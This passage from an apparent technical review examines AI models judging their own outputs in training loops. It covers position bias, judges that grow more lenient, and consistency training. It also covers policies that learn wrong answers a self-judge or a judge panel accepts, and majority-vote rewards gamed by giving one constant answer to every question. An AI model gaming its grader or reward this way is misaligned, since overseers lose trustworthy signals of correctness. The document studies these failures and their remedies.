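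The size and direction of the bias vary between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict failed to reverse when the answers were swapped. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the Llama model seems to have a real positional preference. *BayesJudge* (2026) finds that some recent judges prefer the second position. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a set of summaries, its order-dependent verdicts favored the second position in 794 cases and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when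 the two answers are close in quality.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids having to order them, but the scoring prompt still lists its criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria changed which answer scored highest in 21–38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest bias of the judges tested. Developers who always use the same prompt would not notice this effect because they never vary the order.

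Training can directly reinforce position bias when a judge trains on its own verdicts. If it picks the first answer, labeled A, in 60% of comparisons, then 60% of its training examples end in the letter A, and the next judge can learn A as a default. Wang and colleagues balanced their training set between the two letters for this reason, but balancing doesn't prevent every change in a judge that learns from its own comparisons.

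### A model that grades its own grading

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a meta-judge by comparing its own judgments. The researchers expected progress to stall if the judge didn't improve along with the answers.

After the model has given each of its seven answers 11 judgments, the training data for the judge comes about as follows:

1. For each prompt, the researchers pick the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, because the judge is least certain about it.
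2. The meta-judge sees the question, the answer, the scoring criteria and two of the 11 judgments. It explains which judgment applies the criteria more accurately and names a winner. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and each pair appears in both orders, so one answer needs 110 comparisons.
3. The researchers weight each win by the position in which it occurred and convert the results into ratings.
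4. The judgment with the highest rating becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

If $W_1$ is the total number of wins in first place and $W_2$ the number in second place, the weights are

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2}$$

If there are 70 wins in the first position and 30 in the second, each first-position win counts as 0.3 and each second-position win counts as 0.7. Both positions then receive the same total credit, since $70 \times 0.3$ and $30 \times 0.7$ are both 21.

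The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. If $B_{mn}$ is the credit that judgment $m$ earned against judgment $n$, the ratings $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning.

Every pair of judgments appears in both orders, so a constant preference for one position cancels even without the weights. A judgment that wins in both orders earns $0.3 + 0.7 = 1$. If the first-placed judgment wins both times, each of the two earns 0.3, and if the second-placed one wins both times, each earns 0.7. The weights only affect how strongly an inconsistent pair pulls two ratings together, or how much a single verdict counts when the other one is a tie or unreadable. They can't add information missing from the meta-judge's verdicts.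 If the meta-judge always picked the first judgment, all 11 ratings would be equal and the choice of a training pair would be random.

### What one round of training changed

The researchers report these statistics for the meta-judge in the first two rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring judgment wins | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| Position measure, equal scores | 47.79% | 87.75% |
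| Position measure, different scores | 41.12% | 56.18% |
| Position measure, all comparisons | 43.92% | 68.11% |

At the start, the meta-judge mildly preferred the more generous of two judgments. The chosen judgments therefore tended to give higher scores than the rejected ones, and DPO made generous judgments more likely. The meta-judge shares the weights that DPO updated, and after one round it preferred the more generous judgment in 98% of cases. The higher score probably isn't the more accurate one that often. Swapping the order of the judgments didn't prevent this, because a preference for high scores is the same in both orders.

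This is close to self-reinforcement in the strict sense, because training on the judge's preference made that preference stronger. The evidence comes from one model and one round of change, and the researchers didn't report how training the model only on answers would have changed the preference.

The position figures are harder to interpret because *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* defines them only in a caption about growing biases toward judgments "in the first position". They most naturally mean the percentage of comparisons that the first judgment won, so 50% is neutral. On that reading, the meta-judge slightly favored the second position in round one and clearly favored the first in round two. For judgments with different scores, the bias weakened a little, going from 8.9 points below neutral to 6.2 above. Almost all of the growth in bias came from judgments with equal scores, where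 the distance from neutral rose from 2.2 to 37.8 points.

The figures also don't quite fit together. If the higher-scoring judgment wins 97.68% of comparisons and every pair appears in both orders, the judgment shown first can win at most 52.3% of them, not 56.18%. The researchers may have counted the wins over different sets of comparisons, for example by leaving out pairs with inconsistent verdicts from one count. This mismatch makes the smaller changes uncertain, but it can't explain the jump to 87.75%.

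The model trained on the judgments that the meta-judge selected, not on the meta-judge's verdicts. Those judgments don't mention a first or second place, so the model can't have learned the positional preference by copying it. Training may instead have taught the meta-judge to look mostly for the higher score. When both scores are equal, it may then default to the first judgment. This would explain why the change was concentrated in pairs with equal scores, but nobody has tested it.

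### When every answer gets nearly full marks

The judge also became more lenient. Successive versions scored the same set of answers, all written by the original Llama model, and the mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds of judge training. Because the answers didn't change, the increase comes entirely from the judge. Few experiments on self-judging loops include this kind of test.

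A higher average alone would leave the preference pairs unchanged. The trouble is the ceiling at 5, which compresses the differences.

Suppose a judge gives every answer either 4 or 5. A good answer gets a 5 half the time and a weaker answer a fifth of the time, so their expected scores are 4.5 and 4.2. With 11 judgments per answer, the 0.3 gap is about 1.6 times its standard error. Suppose training then multiplies the odds of a 5 by 100 for both answers. The good answer now gets a 5 in 99.0% of judgments and the weaker one in 96.2%. The gap shrinks to 0.03, only 0.4 times its standard error, and 58% of the time both answers get eleven fives. The judge still favors the good answer by the same margin in log-odds, but this preference is hard to detect from the scores. When the average scores do differ enough to form a preference pair, the difference is due more to a chance 4 than to quality.

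In the experiment, the judge partly avoided this by starting to give scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole points. The researchers note that this helped to distinguish between good answers. They still list saturation as a limitation of their method, because the judge became less able to tell answers apart and further improvements became hard to detect. They also write that the remaining position bias hindered progress in the third round. They had trained on pairs of judgments only in the first two rounds, and used only pairs of answers in the third and fourth.

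### A drifting judge can still be useful

Despite all this, the answers' length-controlled win rate on the benchmark rose in every round, from about 23% to 39% overall. Judge training may not account for all of the four-point lead over the self-rewarding baseline, since the two runs also used different settings of the length rule.

The researchers measured the judge's accuracy by having each model pick the best and worst of seven answers by the original Llama model, then asking GPT-4 whether it agreed. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarded judge in 61.57% of cases and with the baseline's judge in 54.89%, with ties counted as half. Excluding ties, the gap was larger, at 72.34% against 60.00%.

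But the model had already scored 61.66%, or 73.51% without ties, before the first round, when it had been trained as a judge only on human-ranked examples. Two rounds of judge training seem to have preserved an ability that the baseline temporarily lost, but not improved it. By the fourth round, the two methods were nearly equal, at 64.50% and 64.44%.

The gains were also weak on answers that the model hadn't written. On the Open Assistant data, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.20% before the first round to 66.64% after the second, then fell to 62.96% by the fourth. The researchers suspect that training on the model's own answers had moved the judge away from the kind of text that people write. This may matter little in a loop that judges only its own output, but it's a reason not to use the resulting judge elsewhere.

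So the judge became more generous and more sensitive to position while its ranking of answers stayed about as good as before. The drift was fast, but it didn't ruin the policy over four rounds. We don't know whether it would have if judge training had continued.

### Asking in both orders

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and discard the pairs where the two verdicts differ. This doubles the computation needed for judging, and how much it helps depends on how good the judge already is.

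In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured position bias on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its verdict in 44.1% of cases when the answers were swapped, and was right in both orders in only 30.2%. Discarding the pairs with inconsistent verdicts would leave little more than half of the data, and more than 40% of the remaining pairs would still have the wrong label. For a 70-billion-parameter judge they trained, discarding the 21.9% of pairs with inconsistent verdicts would raise accuracy from about 73% to 78%.

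If position matters most when answers are close in quality, the filter discards mostly close pairs, and the policy trains on obvious differences. That may be acceptable early on, but a policy whose answers are all fairly good would lose much of its training data.

### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

Developers can instead train the judge to be consistent. Whitehouse and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. Most of the worse answers responded to an altered question, as in Wang and colleagues' method, and the rest were wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. The table compares this method with simpler training on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is the remainder after subtracting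 the other two.

| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changes | Remainder, mostly wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

Showing both orders without linking their rewards made almost no difference to consistency on this test. Linking the rewards cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%, but accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%. It made some unstable verdicts consistently right, but it also raised the share of consistently wrong verdicts by about three points.

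On JudgeBench, a smaller set of harder pairs, the untrained model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the consistency reward, it was right 52.3% of the time in the first order and 64.6% in the second. The gap between the two orders halved but reversed direction, much as the meta-judge's had.

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links the two orders of each pair when computing the advantage. The judge writes 16 verdicts in each order. A verdict's advantage is the sum of two terms, one comparing its reward with the average over all 32 verdicts and the other with the average for its own order. Verdicts on JudgeBench agreed across orders in 68.86% of cases before training and 81.14% after. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 73.43% with balanced labels, and 77.71% with both orders of every pair and twice the training time. Using only the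 average over all 32 verdicts raised agreement only slightly, to 69.43%.

The share of pairs that this judge got right in both orders rose from 49.14% to 56.86%. Subtracting these figures from the consistency rates shows that the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from 19.7% to 24.3%. On the researchers' own benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, that share rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. *J1* shows the same pattern, which matters when the judge is part of a training loop. A judge can be consistent and still biased, since one that always chose the longer answer would pass every swap test. If consistency training replaces positional errors with errors that depend on the content of answers, it may remove mistakes that mostly cancel out and add some that the policy can learn. Neither team reports whether the new consistent errors have anything in common, so it remains unclear whether this happens.

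Newer judges use variations on the same idea. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, train a judge of answers that contain images. They swap the two answers, swap every reference to them in the judge's notes, and let it redo only the final evaluation, with a reward for consistency. Before they added this reward, the judge chose answer A about twice as often as B, although the correct labels were balanced. Afterwards it chose them about equally often. A verdict can earn the consistency reward even when it is wrong, because a separate reward covers correctness. They also concede that a judge could produce "consistency theater", reasoning that ignores the images but reverses correctly when the answers change places.

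Reinforcement learning doesn't fix position bias unless developers design for it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the accuracy of an earlier judge, RRM-7B, changed by 46.2 points on one test depending on the order of the answers. The paper's own judge, trained with the answers in random order, stayed stable.

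These methods mostly rely on knowing which answer is better. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained judges on labels derived from the judges' own verdicts, and position bias still fell. Their 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 50.0% to 56.1% on JudgeBench, where a verdict counts only if it is right in both answer orders. So training a judge on its own verdicts doesn't always make it more sensitive to position, as it did with the meta-judge. The labels combined eight current verdicts with those from earlier rounds, which may have kept any one round's bias from dominating the labels.

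### Pairwise verdicts or scores

Another way to avoid position bias is to train a judge that scores each answer alone. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. At 8 billion parameters, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%, while the best pairwise judge was right in both orders on 43.9%. Part of that gap exists because the pairwise judge has to be right in both orders. Counting each tie as half correct gives the scoring judge 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge in a single order. Scoring answers alone therefore improved consistency but not accuracy, and ties could become more common if the scores drifted toward the top of the scale.

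Order swapping does not correct that drift. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a reward that addresses both position bias and the drift. The judge sees every pair in both orders, scores each answer and then ranks the two. It earns four points for the right ranking, loses half a point if its scores contradict the ranking, and receives a penalty that grows with the distance between its scores and reference scores. A judge that gave everything full marks would lose points on every mediocre answer. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a pairwise verdict only if it agrees with reference scores for the two answers. Both methods need reference scores, which the meta-judge did not have.

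## Wrong answers that the judge finds convincing

A judge that ignored length, style and position could still give high scores to wrong answers. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a $100 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price. The coat now costs $72, but a model that adds the two discounts gets $70. If the same model then grades its answers, it may add the discounts again, accept $70 and reject $72 when it occasionally produces the correct answer. The preference pair then marks the wrong answer as preferred, and training on it with DPO makes the mistake more likely.

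A model can catch some of its own mistakes when it reads them as a judge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from an outside source. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" could trigger a correction, so the models apparently had the knowledge they needed. A self-judge reads the answer as part of its prompt, so it should catch many errors of this kind. The errors it misses are more likely to come from a false belief or a lack of skill.

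The answer itself can also mislead a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to basic mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately.

### Training against the judge, with a hidden check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a policy trains against a judge with blind spots. In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and graded its own answers without a reference solution. Each round went as follows:

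1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scored each answer for correctness from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same question formed a preference pair.
4. DPO trained the model on these pairs.

Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds. A program compared the final answers with the known solutions, but neither the policy nor the judge saw this check, and it was not used in training. To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format.

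On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepted) rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou also tested longer runs of five rounds on 128 questions. In those runs, the pass rate held near 90% and accuracy showed no clear change. Most of the increase in pass rate therefore came early, and there was little room for it to rise further.

The judge's initial error rates may explain why accuracy didn't improve. It accepted about 96% of right answers but also 65% of wrong ones. Since wrong answers were almost four times as common, about 72% of the accepted answers were wrong, as were about 97% of the rejected ones. If the training questions were similar, most pairs contained two wrong answers, so the model mostly learned which mistakes the judge preferred.

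To separate a change in the answers from a change in the judge, Zhou froze the starting judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On the 128-question test, the share of wrong answers the judge marked correct rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter one and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Because the judge was fixed, the increase came from the models' wrong answers becoming more convincing to it. This comparison doesn't show whether training also made the judge more lenient.

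The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training had a clean structure but incorrect arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the ones it had accepted before training, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain why it accepted them.

A control experiment used the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers that exactly matched the known solution. In this comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points and left accuracy flat. Training on exact matches raised accuracy by three points and changed the difference between pass rate and accuracy by less than one. Retraining on the model's own answers therefore inflates the pass rate only when the judge's verdicts are part of the reward.

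### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

The judge's pass rate depends on the policy's accuracy and on two error rates. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $\text{FNR}$ the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that the judge rejects) and $\text{FPR}$ the false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of the right answers and a share $\text{FPR}$ of the wrong ones, so the pass rate is

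$$p = a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the judge–truth gap, the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

$$p-a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

The inequality holds because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false-negative rate can't be negative. Before training, Zhou's model had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of about 0.036. Its pass rate was therefore $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.716$, which is 0.507 above its accuracy. Training raised this gap to 0.735, close to the maximum of 0.791 for that starting accuracy. More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training because the judge already accepted most wrong answers.

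Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but no pass rate can exceed 1, so no judge could break it. (Only the version that uses the starting accuracy could fail, if training made the model less accurate.) Its use is to show how much room for overstatement a setting has:

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
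| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B model, chain of thought | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

When the model could write out its reasoning first (a chain of thought), the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the gap was small mainly because few wrong answers remained. This result comes from a single run. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

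On harder tasks, the judge still accepts wrong answers even when the model reasons freely. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write programs for recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, limiting its reasoning only with a generous length cap. About 30% of the programs were right, and the model accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Zhou then drew 16 programs per problem and kept the one the judge preferred. This widened the gap from 20 points with a single program to 59, but raised the share that passed the hidden unit tests only from 27% to 29%. The experiment involved no training, but a self-judging loop selects answers in much the same way.

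The effect also varied between model families. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. It didn't rise in the other two. Outputs also became longer in the affected runs, where 40 to 44% hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training, so length may have contributed to the rise. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, perhaps because it was a strict judge that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

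This is one author's preprint, and none of the policies had more than 14 billion parameters. The most dramatic figures come from a setting that developers would normally avoid, because Zhou designed it to produce many errors. But developers do train on problems that their models often get wrong, and the code experiment is a better guide to those cases.

### Errors that fool other judges

If the trained answers exploited a quirk specific to the judge used in training, a different judge would reject them. Zhou tested this by giving answers from before and after training to judges that weren't used in training. The next table shows one run on the full test set. The shares of right answers are calculated from the differences the study reports between the two acceptance rates.

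| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

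In this run, the mildest of the three, every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, and the panel's average false-positive rate rose from 43.6% to 65.1%. The increase was smallest for Llama, but Llama also rejected more right answers, so the panel made more errors of both kinds.

Zhou explains the panel's failure with a shared signal. Suppose an answer's plausibility $s$ influences every judge, and judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. If plausibility is the only thing the judges have in common, the chance that all three members of the panel accept a wrong answer satisfies

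$$P(\text{all three accept}) = \mathbb{E}[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)] \ge \mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

The right-hand side is the result for judges with unrelated errors. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 60% of wrong answers. Judges with unrelated errors would all accept a given wrong answer 22% of the time, but these three do so 38% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept a given wrong answer 73% of the time. Majority voting has the same weakness, because no rule that counts votes for acceptance can reject an answer that every judge accepts.

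The shared signal accounts for only part of the failure. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers. If their errors had been unrelated but just as frequent, all three would still have accepted about 497, or 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge was so permissive.

When Zhou trained the policy with the verdict of all three judges as the reward, the panel's false-positive rate on the 128-question test rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. It belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members, so a less closely related judge might have accepted fewer. Training against Llama alone left a gap of 40 points.

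### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and counted the candidate as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in this test, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

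On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

A judge that solves each problem independently and then compares answers accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of those problems that it gets wrong. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it can't have been judging this way, regardless of its instructions.

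Solving the question before grading may not be enough to protect every judge from convincing wrong answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes an early version of this method, in which GPT-4 solved the question first but with the answers already in its prompt. In many cases, it repeated the exact mistake in those answers. The paper therefore proposes generating the judge's solution separately and then showing it to the judge as a reference, which is closer to solving the question without seeing the answers.

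The size of Zhou's improvement also depends on how much each role could reason. The policy got about 20% of the questions right with its reasoning suppressed, while the same model got 93% right when it solved them as a judge. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver could write 2,048 with its reasoning mode on. Some of the benefit may therefore come from letting the judge reason more. In most self-judging loops the policy can reason too, so the judge would be about as accurate as the policy and share many of its mistakes. Zhou acknowledges that using this check as a reward assumes largely independent errors.

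Zhou used the blind solver's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from before and after training. Accuracy didn't improve, so this is evidence that the method prevents convincing errors from spreading, but not that it teaches the model anything.

The remedy can widen the gap when the judge is a weak solver. Zhou applied the commit-first rule to the 16 programs per coding problem and again kept the judge's favorite. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points. With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one.

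*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) followed populations of candidate solutions as they adapted to a commit-first judge. When the judge's own answer was right, candidates stopped gaining undeserved credit. On a task where the judge's answer was wrong, one population settled at a true score of 0.667, the same as the judge's answer. A second population on that task ended higher, so the judge's mistake doesn't always determine the outcome.

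Open-ended answers are a bigger obstacle, because two good essays or pieces of advice won't match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests in advance, but leaves this to future work. For now, the method doesn't cover open-ended questions, where developers most need model judges.

### When the most common answer becomes the label

If the judge and the policy are the same model and can reason equally well, having the judge solve the problem first amounts to checking one of the model's answers against another. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge then accepts the wrong answer twice as often as the right one. Training on majority votes applies the same test with more samples.

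Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward over many steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every answer that matched the most common result earned a reward of 1. The researchers trained the model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on three others.

Performance peaked at about double the starting model's on all three training sets. On two of them, MATH and a collection of past AIME competition problems, majority votes worked about as well as correct labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after roughly 400–600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with correct labels, then collapsed. Training on MATH led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

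When the reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell, Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs were nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward because it always matches the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a less garbled case. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right result for a question about a spinning wheel, but answered 0.

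*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), like He and colleagues, proves that majority-vote training converges on each question's most common answer. This alone wouldn't ruin the model, because if every question settled on its original majority answer, accuracy would match that of the starting model's majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt. Accuracy can fall below this level only if majority answers change for the worse, as when 0 spreads from one question to the next.

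*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reported a sharp decline in performance under majority-vote training on MATH, in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The time to collapse depends heavily on the model. He and colleagues tracked how often the majority-vote reward agreed with the reward a correct label would give. Agreement had collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with correct labels, so He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of whether a model is worth training further.

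The number of training problems also matters. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model improved on other problems even when they trained it on 32 problems chosen because its initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Shafayat and colleagues, who saw similar stability on a 30-problem set, suggest that the model soon agrees with itself on every problem in a small set. All its answers to a problem then earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model disagrees with itself, so training keeps rewarding any habit that produces agreement on every problem.

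Shafayat and colleagues also compared labels that were updated during training with fixed labels, which were the starting model's majority answers. Training on the fixed labels was much more stable and performance was about as good, which is fairly direct evidence that updating the labels along with the policy contributes to the collapse. Fixed labels also remove the obvious exploit, because a model that answers 0 to every question gets no reward when the stored label is 12.

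Keeping the labels fixed may slow learning, however. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that correct labels would. Their runs were too short to show whether this still matters after hundreds of steps.

Shafayat and colleagues tested two other precautions. One was to stop training early, using correct labels for 1% of the DAPO problems to find when performance peaked. The other was to train only on the third of the problems with the strongest majority agreement, which requires no correct labels. Training on this subset substantially delayed the collapse, and over three passes it performed nearly as well as training on the whole set with correct labels.

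Majority voting's errors on different questions mostly cancel, which gives it an advantage over a judge with a blind spot. In the first training batch that Wilson and colleagues measured, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of the problems where the majority was wrong. A judge that accepts any tidy-looking calculation makes a similar mistake on every question, so its errors should add up. This may be one reason why majority voting initially doubled performance in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, while Zhou's model gained nothing. But Zhou's model also started with far more wrong answers among those it rewarded.

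### Where checking is easier than solving

Researchers have reported real gains from some self-judging experiments. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, one solution is $(7 \times 3) - 2$. A frozen copy of the model judged each solution without a reference answer. Performance rose by about 20%, roughly the same as when a program was the judge.

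Countdown is much easier to judge than GSM8K. Finding an expression may take a long search, but checking one only requires calculating its value and comparing it with the target. A GSM8K answer is usually a single number, which the judge can check only by solving the problem again or following the candidate's reasoning. Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final answer, so the policy couldn't influence the verdict with a plausible explanation.

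Even so, the result depended on the prompt. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, and with all but the most explicit one, the policy learned to make the judge accept wrong solutions. They had refined the prompts to reduce false positives, which they measured with a program that applied the puzzle's rules. The judge had no reference during training, but the researchers had a reliable check when they designed the prompt. Without that check, they might have chosen a prompt that failed.

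They also trained the model on integrals, where differentiating a proposed answer is usually easier than finding it. On a simple set, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones. The false-positive rate rose slowly, but the policy kept improving. Zhou's risk score helps to explain the difference. It multiplies the false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong, which gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. Simonds and colleagues put the model's starting accuracy at 54% after allowing for formatting errors, which gives a score of about 0.05. The score for Zhou's main experiment is 0.51, so rewarded mistakes were about ten times as common when training started there.

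In another experiment, the model also wrote its own practice integrals. It scored 43% on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the starting model. Progress then stopped, and they attribute this to the judge staying frozen while the policy improved. They suggest updating both together in future work, but the majority-vote results give some reason for caution.

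He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown with smaller Qwen3 models. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the judge, but their accuracy later recovered. The share of correct solutions rose throughout. The untrained base model improved with only one of two judging prompts. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to over 80% accuracy.

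## Consistency checks

Simonds and colleagues could refine their judging prompts because a program could check Countdown solutions. Developers have no such program for essays or advice, but they can at least test how stable a label is across slightly different versions of the judge. Most versions should agree when one answer is clearly better, but they may well disagree when two answers are about equally good. Several methods therefore give less weight to a label, or drop it, when versions of a model disagree about it.

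Two preferences from the same model can also disagree, one obtained by prompting it as a judge and the other by computing its implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho(y)$. The implicit reward requires no judging prompt, only the answer's probability under the model and under a reference model.

### Agreement between successive models

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the rankings of two successive models. They worked mainly with Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, which they found too weak to judge by prompt. One round of prompted self-rewarding lowered Llama-3's average test score from 80.2% to 77.6%. They therefore used the implicit reward throughout, with the original model as the reference. After supervised training on about 3,400 human examples, each round works as follows:

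1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The researchers rank the five by the current model's implicit reward, and again by the previous model's.
3. They compute the share of the ten possible pairs of answers that both rankings put in the same order. The average over all prompts is the consistency rate, $C$.
4. For each prompt, the answer that the current model ranks first becomes the chosen one and the answer it ranks last becomes the rejected one.
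5. DPO trains on each pair with weight $C$, and on the same pair with its labels reversed with weight $1-C$.

The paper computes $C$ as $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, $\tau$ is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$ and $C$ is 0.8.

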